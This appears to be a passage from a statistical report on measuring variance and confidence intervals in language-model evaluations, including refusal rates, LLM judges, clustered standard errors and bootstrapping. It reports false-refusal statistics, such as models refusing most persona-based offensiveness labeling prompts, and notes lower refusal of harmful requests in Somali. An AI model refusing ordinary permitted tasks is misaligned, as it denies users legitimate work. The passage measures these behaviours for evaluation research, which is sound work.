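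Running the wording test at temperature 0 avoids Brittlebench's difficulty because the comparison has almost no sampling noise. The test shows that an open-weight model's most likely answer changes with the wording. Because temperature 0 produces only that answer, the test can't measure how much the average answer at temperature 1 changes.

Temperature 0 can exaggerate or hide differences between prompts. Suppose a model chooses "yes" 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. At temperature 0 it always answers yes to the first and no to the second, although the true rates are only 10 points apart. If the rates are 60% and 95%, it answers yes both times, and the 35-point gap disappears.

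The seed test has a different limit, since it measures $p(1-p)$ for one wording rather than the average over wordings. Under Beta(0.2, 1.8), the median prompt has a rate of 1.4% and a variance of about 0.014, while the average variance across prompts is 0.06. A seed test on the median prompt would therefore underestimate the sample-level variance by a factor of about four.

The three commercial models ran at their providers' default settings throughout. Nguyen and Ahmad note that the measured seed variation for these models is a lower bound, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no seed variation on any question. Where sampling was random, collecting one answer per wording mixes the effect of the wording with sampling noise, as in Brittlebench, so the ratio would count the sampling noise twice.

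Adding standard deviations also overstates the combined noise, because when the sources are independent, their variances add instead. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a conservative upper bound. Recomputing the ratio from their published table with the square root of the summed variances leaves about 37 of the 117 combinations (32%) above 1. Their conclusion that many of these measurements are too noisy to interpret still holds, but the 42% depends partly on adding standard deviations.

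Separating prompt-level and sample-level variance properly would require repeated samples under every wording at the temperature of interest. Two samples under each of the 30 wordings would take 60 calls per question, compared with the 40 used, and would support the subtraction estimator directly.

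## Designs with several sources of variance

Prompts can have different refusal rates because they make different requests or because they put the same request in different templates. The prompt-level variance estimated so far combines both effects. The label on each response also depends on the judge. To decide whether to sample more requests, templates or judges, a tester has to estimate the variance from each source separately, and only some ways of combining them in a design allow this.

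### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested design, each request has its own paraphrases.

| Request (invented) | Wordings |
|---|---|
| A: Close a frozen program | A1, A2, A3 |
| B: Recover a forgotten password | B1, B2, B3 |

In a crossed design, every request appears in every template.

| Request (invented) | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close a frozen program | A in 1 | A in 2 | A in 3 |
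| B: Recover a forgotten password | B in 1 | B in 2 | B in 3 |

ParaGuard has a nested design, with five generated variants of each seed question. Hua and colleagues put every benchmark question into the same 12 templates, which is a crossed design.

In a nested design, each request has its own paraphrases, so the design can show how much the rate varies among wordings of one request, but not whether a particular wording raises refusals for requests in general. A crossed design can show this because it applies the same templates to every request, which lets the tester average each template over all the requests. However, the tester can only use changes that fit every request, such as adding "Question:" at the start. Replacing "kill" with "close" wouldn't work for a question about passwords.

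### When a template raises some rates and lowers others

Suppose a tester puts four requests into a plain template and into one that begins "For a computer security course, explain:".

| Request (invented refusal rates) | Plain template | Security course template |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a frozen program | 4% | 16% |
| See which programs start by themselves | 2% | 12% |
| Recover a forgotten password | 18% | 6% |
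| Find out who is using my Wi-Fi | 16% | 6% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

The security course makes the first two requests look more suspicious and gives the last two an innocent purpose. The template doesn't change the average refusal rate, but it changes the rate for every request by at least 10 points. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. If the tester had tried only the first request, she would have concluded that the template quadruples refusals.

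To measure the interaction, she subtracts the rate expected from the request and template averages from each observed rate. The first request averages 10% and the two templates have the same overall average, so the expected rate is 10% in both. The observed rates are 4% and 16%, so the interaction is minus 6 points in one template and plus 6 in the other.

### The variance with requests, templates and samples

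Let $Y_{rts}$ be the label of sample $s$ from request $r$ in template $t$. The crossed design has the model

$$Y_{rts} = \mu + R_r + T_t + (RT)_{rt} + \varepsilon_{rts}.$$

Here $R_r$ is the request's effect, $T_t$ is the template's effect across all requests, $(RT)_{rt}$ is their interaction and $\varepsilon_{rts}$ is the variation between repeated samples. Each has mean zero and its own variance. With $n_R$ requests, $n_T$ templates and $n_S$ samples of each combination, the average label has variance

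$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma_{RT}^2}{n_R n_T} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_R n_T n_S}.$$

Adding requests shrinks every term except the template term, and adding templates shrinks every term except the request term. Adding samples per prompt shrinks only the last term.

In the invented study, the prompt-level variance was 0.03 and the sample-level variance was 0.06. Suppose requests account for 0.018 of the 0.03, templates for 0.003 and their interaction for 0.009. The table shows each term in squared percentage points for four ways to allocate 1,000 samples.

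| Requests × templates × samples (invented) | Request | Template | Interaction | Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5 × 20 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.1 points |
| 50 × 1 × 20 | 3.6 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 points |
| 50 × 5 × 4 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 points |
| 100 × 10 × 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 points |

The first two designs both have 50 prompts with 20 samples each. Their standard errors are about twice the 2.6 points for 50 independently drawn prompts, because their prompts share requests or a template. In the second design, the template has the smallest variance of the four sources but contributes most of the error, because the design uses only one template. If the tester's claim covers only that template, the template term drops out and the standard error is 2.4 points.

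In a nested design, the template effect and the interaction combine into one wording variance, here 0.012, which the formula divides by the total number of prompts. Ten requests with five paraphrases each would give a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.6 points for fifty requests with one independently drawn wording each, the same as for fifty independent prompts.

The tester can add judges to the formula in the same way, dividing the variance from each source by the number of levels of every random factor involved. If several judges label the same responses, she adds the variance in judges' overall leniency, divided by the number of judges, and the request × judge variance, divided by the number of requests times the number of judges. Drawing more samples per request shrinks neither term. To separate a judge's inconsistency from its stable disagreement with other judges, she also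 has to run each judge more than once on the same response.

If her purpose is to compare two models on the same templates, a template affects the difference between their rates only when it raises one model's rate more than the other's. Effects like this caused the changes in model rankings that Sclar and colleagues saw when the prompt format changed.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists faced the same problem with essay grades, which depend on the pupil, the topic and the grader. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the standard solution, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book. First, a G-study crosses the factors and estimates the variance each contributes. The D-study ("D" for decision) is only a calculation that puts those estimates into the variance formula, along with the numbers of requests, templates, judges and samples a tester is considering.

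The G-study estimates extend the earlier subtraction. The variance of the observed template averages, for example, has the expected value

$$\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_{RT}^2}{n_R} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_R n_S},$$

so the tester estimates the last two terms from the differences within the table and subtracts them. Software usually uses restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that best fit all the data at once and also copes with missing cells.

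A factor with few levels gives a poor estimate of its variance, however many samples there are. With five templates, normally distributed effects and no other noise, the 95% interval for $\sigma_T^2$ runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. That uncertainty carries over to any D-study result that uses the estimate.

Messing tested a small G-study on judges' ratings of political leaning. A pilot with 30 items, three wordings and five repeats was enough to identify the largest sources of variance. The variance it projected for the full study was within 5.8% of the actual value when judges compared two responses, but 25.5% too low when they rated each response from 1 to 5. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so a projection from separately collected data would probably be somewhat less accurate.

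### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, applies generalizability theory to language models. It treats items and wordings as random factors, and temperature and the choice of model as fixed ones. For the fixed factors, testers report how much the result depends on their choices. The statistical model includes interactions between pairs of factors and covers either the tested model or the judge, but not both at once.

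Messing's safety application concerns the judge. It uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories. Messing took three prompts from each category and collected responses to all 36 from four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Dropping three refusals left 141 prompt-response pairs. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled each pair safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of the instructions at three temperatures and repeated every combination eight times, which produced 50,760 labels.

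The judges called 94% of items safe on average. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the largest source of variance is item × judge, at 44%, which means the judges disagreed about which items were unsafe. The middle column below gives Messing's shares of variance for a single label. The right column gives approximate shares for the average over the whole design, calculated from his formula and projections.

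| Source | Share of the variance of one label | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2% | about 30% |
| Repeats | 28.5% | under 1% |
| Item, including hazard category | 22.1% | about 45% |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | about 2% |
| Wording × judge and smaller terms | 1.2% | about 23% |

The two columns differ because averaging shrinks the sources by different factors. The formula divides the variance between repeats by all 16,920 labels at one temperature, but it divides the wording × judge variance by only 15, for five wordings and three judges. We can infer the 23% from two of Messing's projections. The first is that doubling the items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%. Doubling the items halves every term that involves items, so these terms make up 77.4% of the variance, and adding items does not reduce the other 22.6%. The second is that using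 a single judge would increase the variance by 106%. Item × judge explains about 60 percentage points of that increase, so nearly all of the remainder must come from wording × judge. Wording × judge variance arises when rephrasing an instruction makes one judge stricter and another more lenient.

Messing concludes that prompt engineering is not the bottleneck and that testers should add judges or items. This is right about the overall effect of how the instructions are worded. But by the same formula, using one wording instead of five would roughly double the variance of the average, about as much as using one judge instead of three.

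The standard error for the full design is 1.4 points. It excludes differences in the judges' overall leniency because Messing treats the judges as fixed. A simulation he based on the safety data implies that the variance in overall leniency is about 70% of the wording × judge variance. If the three judges are instead treated as a sample of those a tester might have used, overall leniency becomes the largest source, at about 44% of the variance of the average. Item × judge then accounts for about 17%, and the standard error rises to about 1.9 points.

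The formula also assumes that the 141 items are independent, but they come from 36 prompts, and four responses to the same prompt are probably more alike than responses to different ones. If so, the true standard error for new prompts is larger still.

Messing tested whether the judges disagreed because the panel mixed strong and weak models. On 24 of the items, the item × judge interaction made up 23.8% of the variance for the original judges, 28.3% for three open-weight judges, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing takes these results as refuting the explanation. They do count against it, but the 24 items are mostly safe and include very few borderline cases, and the original judges' share was 23.8% on them compared with 44% on the full set.

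He also computed a simple interval from each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature. These intervals contained the average of the full design 80% of the time, compared with 93% for his own intervals. The gap has to come from effects that all the items share, such as wording × judge. Messing attributes it to item × judge, but the simple formula already includes the variation between items in one judge's scores. In a separate simulation, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around an average that the choice of wording, judge and temperature had shifted. Messing had rescaled the variances to make each omission visible, so the simulation shows why coverage falls but not how far it would typically fall.

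Unmeasured variance also lets developers inflate their scores by trying several setups and reporting the best. In Messing's simulation based on the safety data, this adds about 6 points to the safe rate. Averaging over several judges and wordings leaves less variance to exploit, but it can't remove errors that the judges share.

### Which wording was varied

The five wordings were paraphrases of the instructions to the judge. The requests to the four tested models kept their original wording, and the models' responses stayed the same. The small wording shares in Messing's results therefore don't measure how much those models' behavior depends on how people phrase a request. Sclar and colleagues instead changed the format of the prompts that the tested model answered, which changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

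The result for the judge's instructions also depends on the items. Most were plainly safe, and a judge will call a harmless recipe safe under any reasonable instructions. The wording could matter more in a set of borderline responses. Messing treats the estimates as a lower bound because a Claude model wrote the paraphrases, and its wordings may resemble each other more than those of different researchers would.

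AILuminate's grades come from a fixed group of safety evaluator models, not from the three judges in this study, so the 44% doesn't measure error in those grades. Messing lists MLCommons as one of his two affiliations, and the paper's statement on funding and conflicts of interest is still a placeholder. A finding that judges disagree does little to promote a safety benchmark, but an independent replication would be useful.

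### Creative tasks: twelve models and one plastic bottle

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 samples from each model for each prompt. An automated system scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas.

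| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt share for originality is large because five of the prompts used strategies such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or that it should avoid generic ideas. Four others made small changes, such as rephrasing or added typos, and scored about the same as the baseline. An instruction to avoid generic ideas changes the request, so most of the 36% is not sensitivity to wording in this report's sense. The interaction between model and prompt is also substantial. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the creative persona and as low as eleventh with other prompts.

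Within-model variance was 10% to 34%, so one sample can mislead, and Haase and colleagues recommend taking several. But the originality figure partly reflects how they scored responses. They averaged the scores of the ideas in each response, and GPT-5.1 gave more than 150 ideas per response, while Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14. Averaging over 150 ideas removes much of the randomness a user would see in a single idea. The study also used only one object, so it can't separate a prompt's general effect from its effect on questions about bottles.

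### False refusals: persona, wording, task and model

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured refusals directly. They asked 16 open-weight models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. The prompts asked how a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status would label the text. Fifteen personas and nine wordings make 135 combinations, and each text received ten drawn at random. This partly crossed design keeps the factors balanced with far fewer prompts than a fully crossed one.

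Models refused 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the sentence prompts. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87% and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ranked the model as the most influential of the four factors, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Wording also had relatively weak effects in a logistic regression that predicted refusals from all four factors together.

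That ranking does not show a large interaction between model and answer format. The nine wordings combine three phrasings with three answer formats: a free answer, a label only, and a label with an explicit demand to choose one. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of offensiveness prompts with the free format and 13.2% across all formats, and Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52.0% and 17.3%. If the formats were equally common, as the design intended, the other two produced almost no refusals from either model, so adding "Only answer with the label" removed nearly all refusals. Wording still came last overall because several models rarely refused in any format and the analyses estimated each factor's effect across all models without interactions.

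Persona effects also depended on the model. Most Llama models refused most often for Black and White personas, while Qwen 1.5 32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender personas.

The refusal counts could be biased in favor of the free format. The program searched the start of each response for phrases including "no," and "no.", but "No," can be an ordinary answer to some prompts, such as "Would a [persona] classify…?" The study collected one response per prompt at temperature zero, so it can't measure how much refusals vary between samples.

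### Why the percentages are not comparable

| | Messing, safety | Haase and colleagues | Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Judges' safety labels | Originality and number of ideas | Refusals |
| Changes to the prompt | Paraphrased judge instructions | Five strategies, four small edits | Three phrasings × three answer formats, plus personas |
| Requests | 36 | 1 | About 12,700 texts in three tasks |
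| Repeats per combination | 8 | 100 | None |
| Influence of wording | About 5% of label variance, mostly through interactions | 36% or 4%, including strategies | Last of four factors |

Each source's percentage of the variance depends on which other sources are included in the total. Haase and colleagues included differences between 12 models, which don't matter to someone estimating one model's rate. If we remove the model component and count the interaction as part of the prompt effect, prompts account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in the number of ideas, figures close in meaning to the intraclass correlation. Adding more models that behave alike would lower the model share in the original table and raise the others, even if each model's responses to the prompts stayed the same.

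The variance shares also depend on the scale. When Messing repeated his safety analysis on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the item × judge share rose from 44% to 87% with the same labels.

For refusals, the influence measure that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used is the average gap between the refusal rate at each level of a factor and the overall rate, divided by twice the total variance. This measure is not a share of variance. Suppose a model refuses 0% of the time with one template and 20% with another, and the templates are equally common. The average gap is 10 points and the total variance is 0.09, so the measure is $0.10/0.18$, or 56%. The variance between the templates is $0.10^2 = 0.01$, which is 11% of the total.

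Variances are easier to reuse than percentages of the total variance. A tester who knows that templates have a variance of 0.003 on the probability scale can put that number into the formula for her own design, provided that her model, requests and templates resemble those in the study. If a paper reports only that templates caused 3% of the variance, she first needs the total variance and a list of what it included.

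## Confidence intervals when samples are grouped by prompt

A tester can compute a valid confidence interval for a behavior rate without estimating every variance component. If she knows which samples belong together, she can calculate the standard error from how far each group's results lie from the overall average. It is harder to choose the groups, and to handle cases where there are only a few groups or the behavior never appears.

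### The clustered standard error

Let $y_{ij}$ be the label of sample $j$ from prompt $i$, and let $\bar y$ be the average of all $N$ labels. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that adds the missing covariances to the simple formula:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{simple}}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_j \sum_{l \neq j} (y_{ij}-\bar y)(y_{il}-\bar y)}.$$

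The triple sum covers every pair of different samples from the same prompt. A pair increases the variance if both labels are on the same side of the average and decreases it otherwise. If samples from the same prompt are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the variance is close to what the simple formula gives.

There is an easier way to compute almost exactly the same number:

1. Subtract the overall average from every label.
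2. Add up these differences within each prompt.
3. Square each prompt's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by $N$.

In the invented study with 50 prompts and 20 samples each, the average refusal rate is 10%, or 2 refusals per prompt. The standard error comes from squaring each prompt's difference from 2 and adding the squares. The prompt with 15 refusals is 13 above the average and contributes 169. Each of the 29 prompts without refusals is 2 below and contributes 4. Over all 50 prompts, the squares sum to 650, so the standard error is $\sqrt{650}/1000$, or 2.55 percentage points. The 95% interval is 5.0% to 15.0%, compared with 8.1% to 11.9% from the simple formula.

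Of the 650, 90 comes from the individual labels and the other 560 comes from pairs that share a prompt. The simple formula includes only the 90. The three prompts with the most refusals account for 390 of the 650, so the width of the interval depends heavily on three of the 50 prompts.

If some runs crash and prompts have different numbers of samples, the procedure still works, but the plain average gives more weight to prompts with more samples. To weight prompts equally, the tester averages the observed rates of the $m$ prompts and uses the earlier formula $\sqrt{s^2/m}$ for the standard error. The result here is 2.58 points, slightly more than 2.55 because $s^2$ is computed by dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$.

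Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has each math question in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
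| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which explains part of the difference between them. The rest comes from how similar answers are within each group. If all groups in a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply intraclass correlations of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so that readers can spot the problem even if the published intervals don't account for it.

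### What to cluster on

The formula assumes that the groups are independent draws, so the tester should cluster on whatever she drew independently. If she drew 50 unrelated prompts, the groups are prompts. If she drew ten requests and wrote five paraphrases of each, the groups are requests, because a request that tends to trigger the behavior raises the rates of all five paraphrases.

Suppose requests account for 0.018 of the prompt-level variance in the invented study and paraphrases for 0.012, as in the earlier nested design. The true standard error is then 4.6 points. Clustering on prompts would typically give an estimate of about 2.5 points, because it treats 50 related prompts as independent.

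A confidence interval needs to account for clustering by topic only if topic is a random factor, meaning that the topics tested stand in for a larger set. If a tester picks three topics to represent everything users ask, she has three clusters, however many prompts she writes about each.

Large groups can make a score noticeably less precise even when their members are only weakly correlated. In Qiu's data from SWE-bench Verified, the intraclass correlation within software repositories was only about 0.04, but the standard deviation of a score on 40 tasks rose from 7.1 points with randomly chosen tasks to 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories.

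In a crossed design, two prompts can share a request or a template, and clustering on only one ignores the correlation from the other. MGSM is crossed because every question appears in every language. Miller clusters it on questions alone, which is right for a claim about those languages but leaves out the uncertainty in extending the claim to other languages.

If the claim covers new requests and new templates, both need clustering. With a complete table of requests and templates and the same number of samples in each cell, the variance of the average is

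$$\frac{s_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{s_T^2}{n_T} - \frac{s_{RT}^2}{n_R n_T}.$$

Here $s_R^2$ is the variance of the request averages and $s_T^2$ is the variance of the template averages. In the last term, $s_{RT}^2$ is the sum of the squared residuals divided by $(n_R-1)(n_T-1)$, where a residual is the part of a cell rate that the request and template averages don't predict. The formula subtracts this term because the first two terms both include it.

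For ten requests, five templates and 20 samples per cell, with the invented variances from the crossed design, the three terms are typically 20.4, 8.4 and 2.4 squared percentage points. The result is 26.4, for a standard error of 5.1 points. Clustering on requests alone would give 4.5 points, and on templates alone 2.9. Statistical software offers a similar calculation, called two-way clustering, for incomplete tables. It tends to underestimate the standard error when either factor has few levels, as with the five templates here.

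### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. For the invented study:

1. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50, with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 18 will not appear at all.
2. Keep all 20 labels of each prompt drawn, and include them twice if the prompt came up twice.
3. Compute the refusal rate of these 1,000 labels.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates.

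The bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 5.4% to 15.3%. The interval extends further above 10% than below because the observed rates are skewed, and some draws include the high-rate prompts several times. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The method is useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two refusal rates.

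The tester can also redraw labels within prompts, and whether she should depends on the estimand.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error (invented data) | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, keeping their labels | 2.55 points | Rate for the population of prompts |
| Prompts, then labels within each | 2.66 points | Same, but slightly too wide |
| Only labels, within the same 50 prompts | 0.76 points | Rate for the list of 50 prompts |
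| All 1,000 labels, ignoring prompts | 0.95 points | Neither |

Redrawing both the prompts and the samples within each prompt counts sampling noise twice, because the prompts' observed rates already vary partly by chance. This hardly matters with 20 samples per prompt, but with five, the interval would be about 11% too wide if the prompts' true rates followed a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution.

### When there are few prompts

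The tester estimates the standard error from the same prompts, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. The usual correction is to replace the multiplier of 1.96, which assumes a known standard error, with one from the t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The new multiplier is 2.01 for 50 prompts, 2.26 for ten and 4.30 for three.

The original version of the invented study had ten prompts with 100 samples each, and 100 refusals in total. The t correction widens its interval so much that the lower end is negative. One remedy is to compute the interval for the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, and convert the ends back to percentages. The standard error of the log-odds is approximately the standard error of $\hat p$ divided by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated rate.

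| 95% interval (invented data) | 10 prompts × 100 samples | 50 prompts × 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Clustered, multiplier 1.96 | 0.2% to 19.8% | 5.0% to 15.0% |
| Clustered, t multiplier | −1.4% to 21.4% | 4.8% to 15.2% |
| Clustered, t multiplier, log-odds scale | 3.0% to 28.2% | 5.9% to 16.5% |

Neither remedy can make up for prompts missing from the sample. With the all-or-nothing model, 35% of random samples of ten prompts include none that the model refuses, and the interval is then 0% to 0%, so coverage can't exceed 65% whatever the multiplier.

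In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal-curve interval, in small tests. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% normal-curve intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller tests.

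Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions. Clustered standard errors again gave too little coverage in small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups came close to the target at every size. But they used the normal multiplier for their clustered intervals, and a t multiplier would have reduced the shortfall. They say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. That is too pessimistic, because Qiu lists two corrections for few clusters. CR2 adjusts the standard error for its downward bias, and the wild cluster bootstrap keeps every group but randomly flips the signs of the deviations, with all deviations in a group flipped together. Both help, but neither adds information about groups outside the sample.

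The ordinary cluster bootstrap does not include a t correction. For the ten prompts, its standard error is 4.8 points, compared with 5.0 from the formula, and its percentiles fall roughly 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. The resulting interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval.

Qiu measured the consequences using real model answers. Each sample had 100 math problems, drawn from a varying number of GSM-Symbolic templates, and Qiu checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool.

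| Templates behind the 100 problems | Coverage, independent samples | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 51% | 85% |

The simple interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the spread of the scores more than tripled. The bootstrap had much better coverage, but it still fell to 85% with ten templates. Qiu had divided the templates among three difficulty levels, which left only three or four per level to resample. On SWE-bench Verified, a bootstrap over repositories had coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width.

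When a test has too few prompts to estimate the intraclass correlation well, earlier data can supply an estimate. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 from 15 other questions and multiplied the simple standard error by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten problems each, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Testers therefore have reason to be wary of using it for at-least-once refusal rates.

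### Rates of 0% and 100%

If every label is the same, the estimated variance is zero. The simple formula, the clustered formula and every version of the bootstrap then give an interval of zero width, even though the tester is still uncertain about the true rate.

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali by giving four open-weight models 100 harmful requests in both languages, with one sample per prompt at temperature zero. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 English requests. A bootstrap interval for either result would have run from 100% to 100%, so Dahir reported Wilson intervals instead, which run from 96% to 100%. The other refusal rates have bootstrap intervals, such as 3% to 12% for Llama's 7% in Somali.

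The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate $p$ that is compatible with the result, meaning that the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The crucial difference is that it computes the standard error from the candidate rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, instead of from the observed rate. A true refusal rate of 97% has a standard error of 1.7 points with 100 prompts, so 100 refusals in 100 would not be surprising. In general, with $z = 1.96$ and an observed rate $\hat p$, the interval is

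$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a simple Bayesian one. They prefer this interval to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees its coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

The Wilson formula also assumes independent samples. For 100 refusals in 1,000 labels, it gives 8.3% to 12.0%, which is no better for the population of prompts than the interval from the simple formula. Replacing $n$ with the effective sample size of about 136 gives 6.0% to 16.2%, which is reasonable for the invented study. But when the behavior never appears, the data contain no information about the intraclass correlation, so the tester can't use them to compute an effective sample size.

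Suppose a second invented study also has 50 prompts with 20 samples each, but finds no refusals. If the samples were independent and the true refusal rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound would be 0.3%.

This bound is correct for these 50 prompts, even if their rates differ. For any given average rate, seeing no refusals is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, so differences between prompts only make the bound more conservative.

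To draw a conclusion about the population of prompts, the tester can count prompts instead of samples. Let $q$ be the share of prompts that would show at least one refusal in 20 samples. The chance that 50 random prompts would all show no refusals is $(1-q)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is 5.8%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of prompts would show at least one refusal in 20 samples.

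The 5.8% figure is also an upper bound on the ordinary refusal rate, because a prompt's chance of at least one refusal in 20 samples is never lower than its chance in one. The bound is cautious, since the ordinary rate could be that high only if the model always refused a few prompts and never refused the rest.

| Assumption about the population (invented: 0 refusals in 50 × 20) | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
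|---|---|
| Every prompt has the same rate | 0.3% |
| Beta distribution, intraclass correlation of 1/3 | 1.1% |
| None | 5.8% |

The middle row uses the intraclass correlation from the earlier hypothetical study, and a tester would need some reason to believe it carries over to a behavior she hasn't seen. If she took 200 samples from each prompt and still didn't observe the behavior, the first bound would fall to 0.03%, but the last would stay at 5.8%. With one sample from each of 1,000 different prompts, a bound of 0.3% would be valid without any assumption about how the rates vary between prompts.

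Apollo ran GPT-6 Astra 20,000 times and found no false labels, which gives an upper bound of about 0.015% on the false-label rate for the prompts it used. But all the runs used one simulated task, so they put almost no limit on the rate across other research tasks.

### Published intervals that leave out a source of variance

Clustering on prompts doesn't account for error shared by the whole data set, such as error from using a single judge or a single wording of its instructions. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three language models judged every match, each with five wordings of the instructions. He then computed simple 95% intervals from one judge with one wording at a time and checked whether they contained the average over all three judges and five wordings.

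Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed while the shift from the choice of judge and wording stayed the same. The drop is much smaller than in Messing's simulation with rescaled variances, but this result is better evidence because it uses actual judgments. Clustering on matches would not have prevented the drop, because data from a single judge with a single wording cannot be used to estimate the variance between judges and wordings.

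Messing's own intervals had coverage of 95% or above. With many matches they were too wide for this check, because they allow for new judges and wordings, while the true value in the check was an average over the judges and wordings he used. For that narrower target, he suggests keeping them fixed and bootstrapping over matches.

Other published intervals cover only the variation between reruns. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its leaderboard computes intervals from the differences between repeated trials of the same task. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials of 17 models, using intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and for the harness, the software that gives a model its system prompt and tools and runs it step by step. The harness matters when comparing models because it can help one more than another, an effect whose standard deviation he estimated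 at 3.5 points.

When he ranked the models by score, the leaderboard's intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models, and his separated none. Adjacent models are the hardest to tell apart, so this doesn't mean that the whole ranking is noise. The leaderboard's intervals suit a claim about those 89 tasks in one harness, but they are too narrow to support the claim that one model is better at command-line work, which is how people tend to read a leaderboard.

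OpenAI acknowledges the same limitation in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which Messing quotes. The company resamples "model attempts per problem", which it says "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The equivalent method in the invented study redraws labels within the same 50 prompts and gives a standard error of 0.76 points, less than a third of the standard error for the population.

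### Recommendations from evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses a confidence interval based on data type and sample size. It uses the Wilson interval for a single rate from yes-or-no labels and the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no results. For an average of scores between 0 and 1, it uses a "logit-t" interval, which combines the t distribution with the log-odds scale. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

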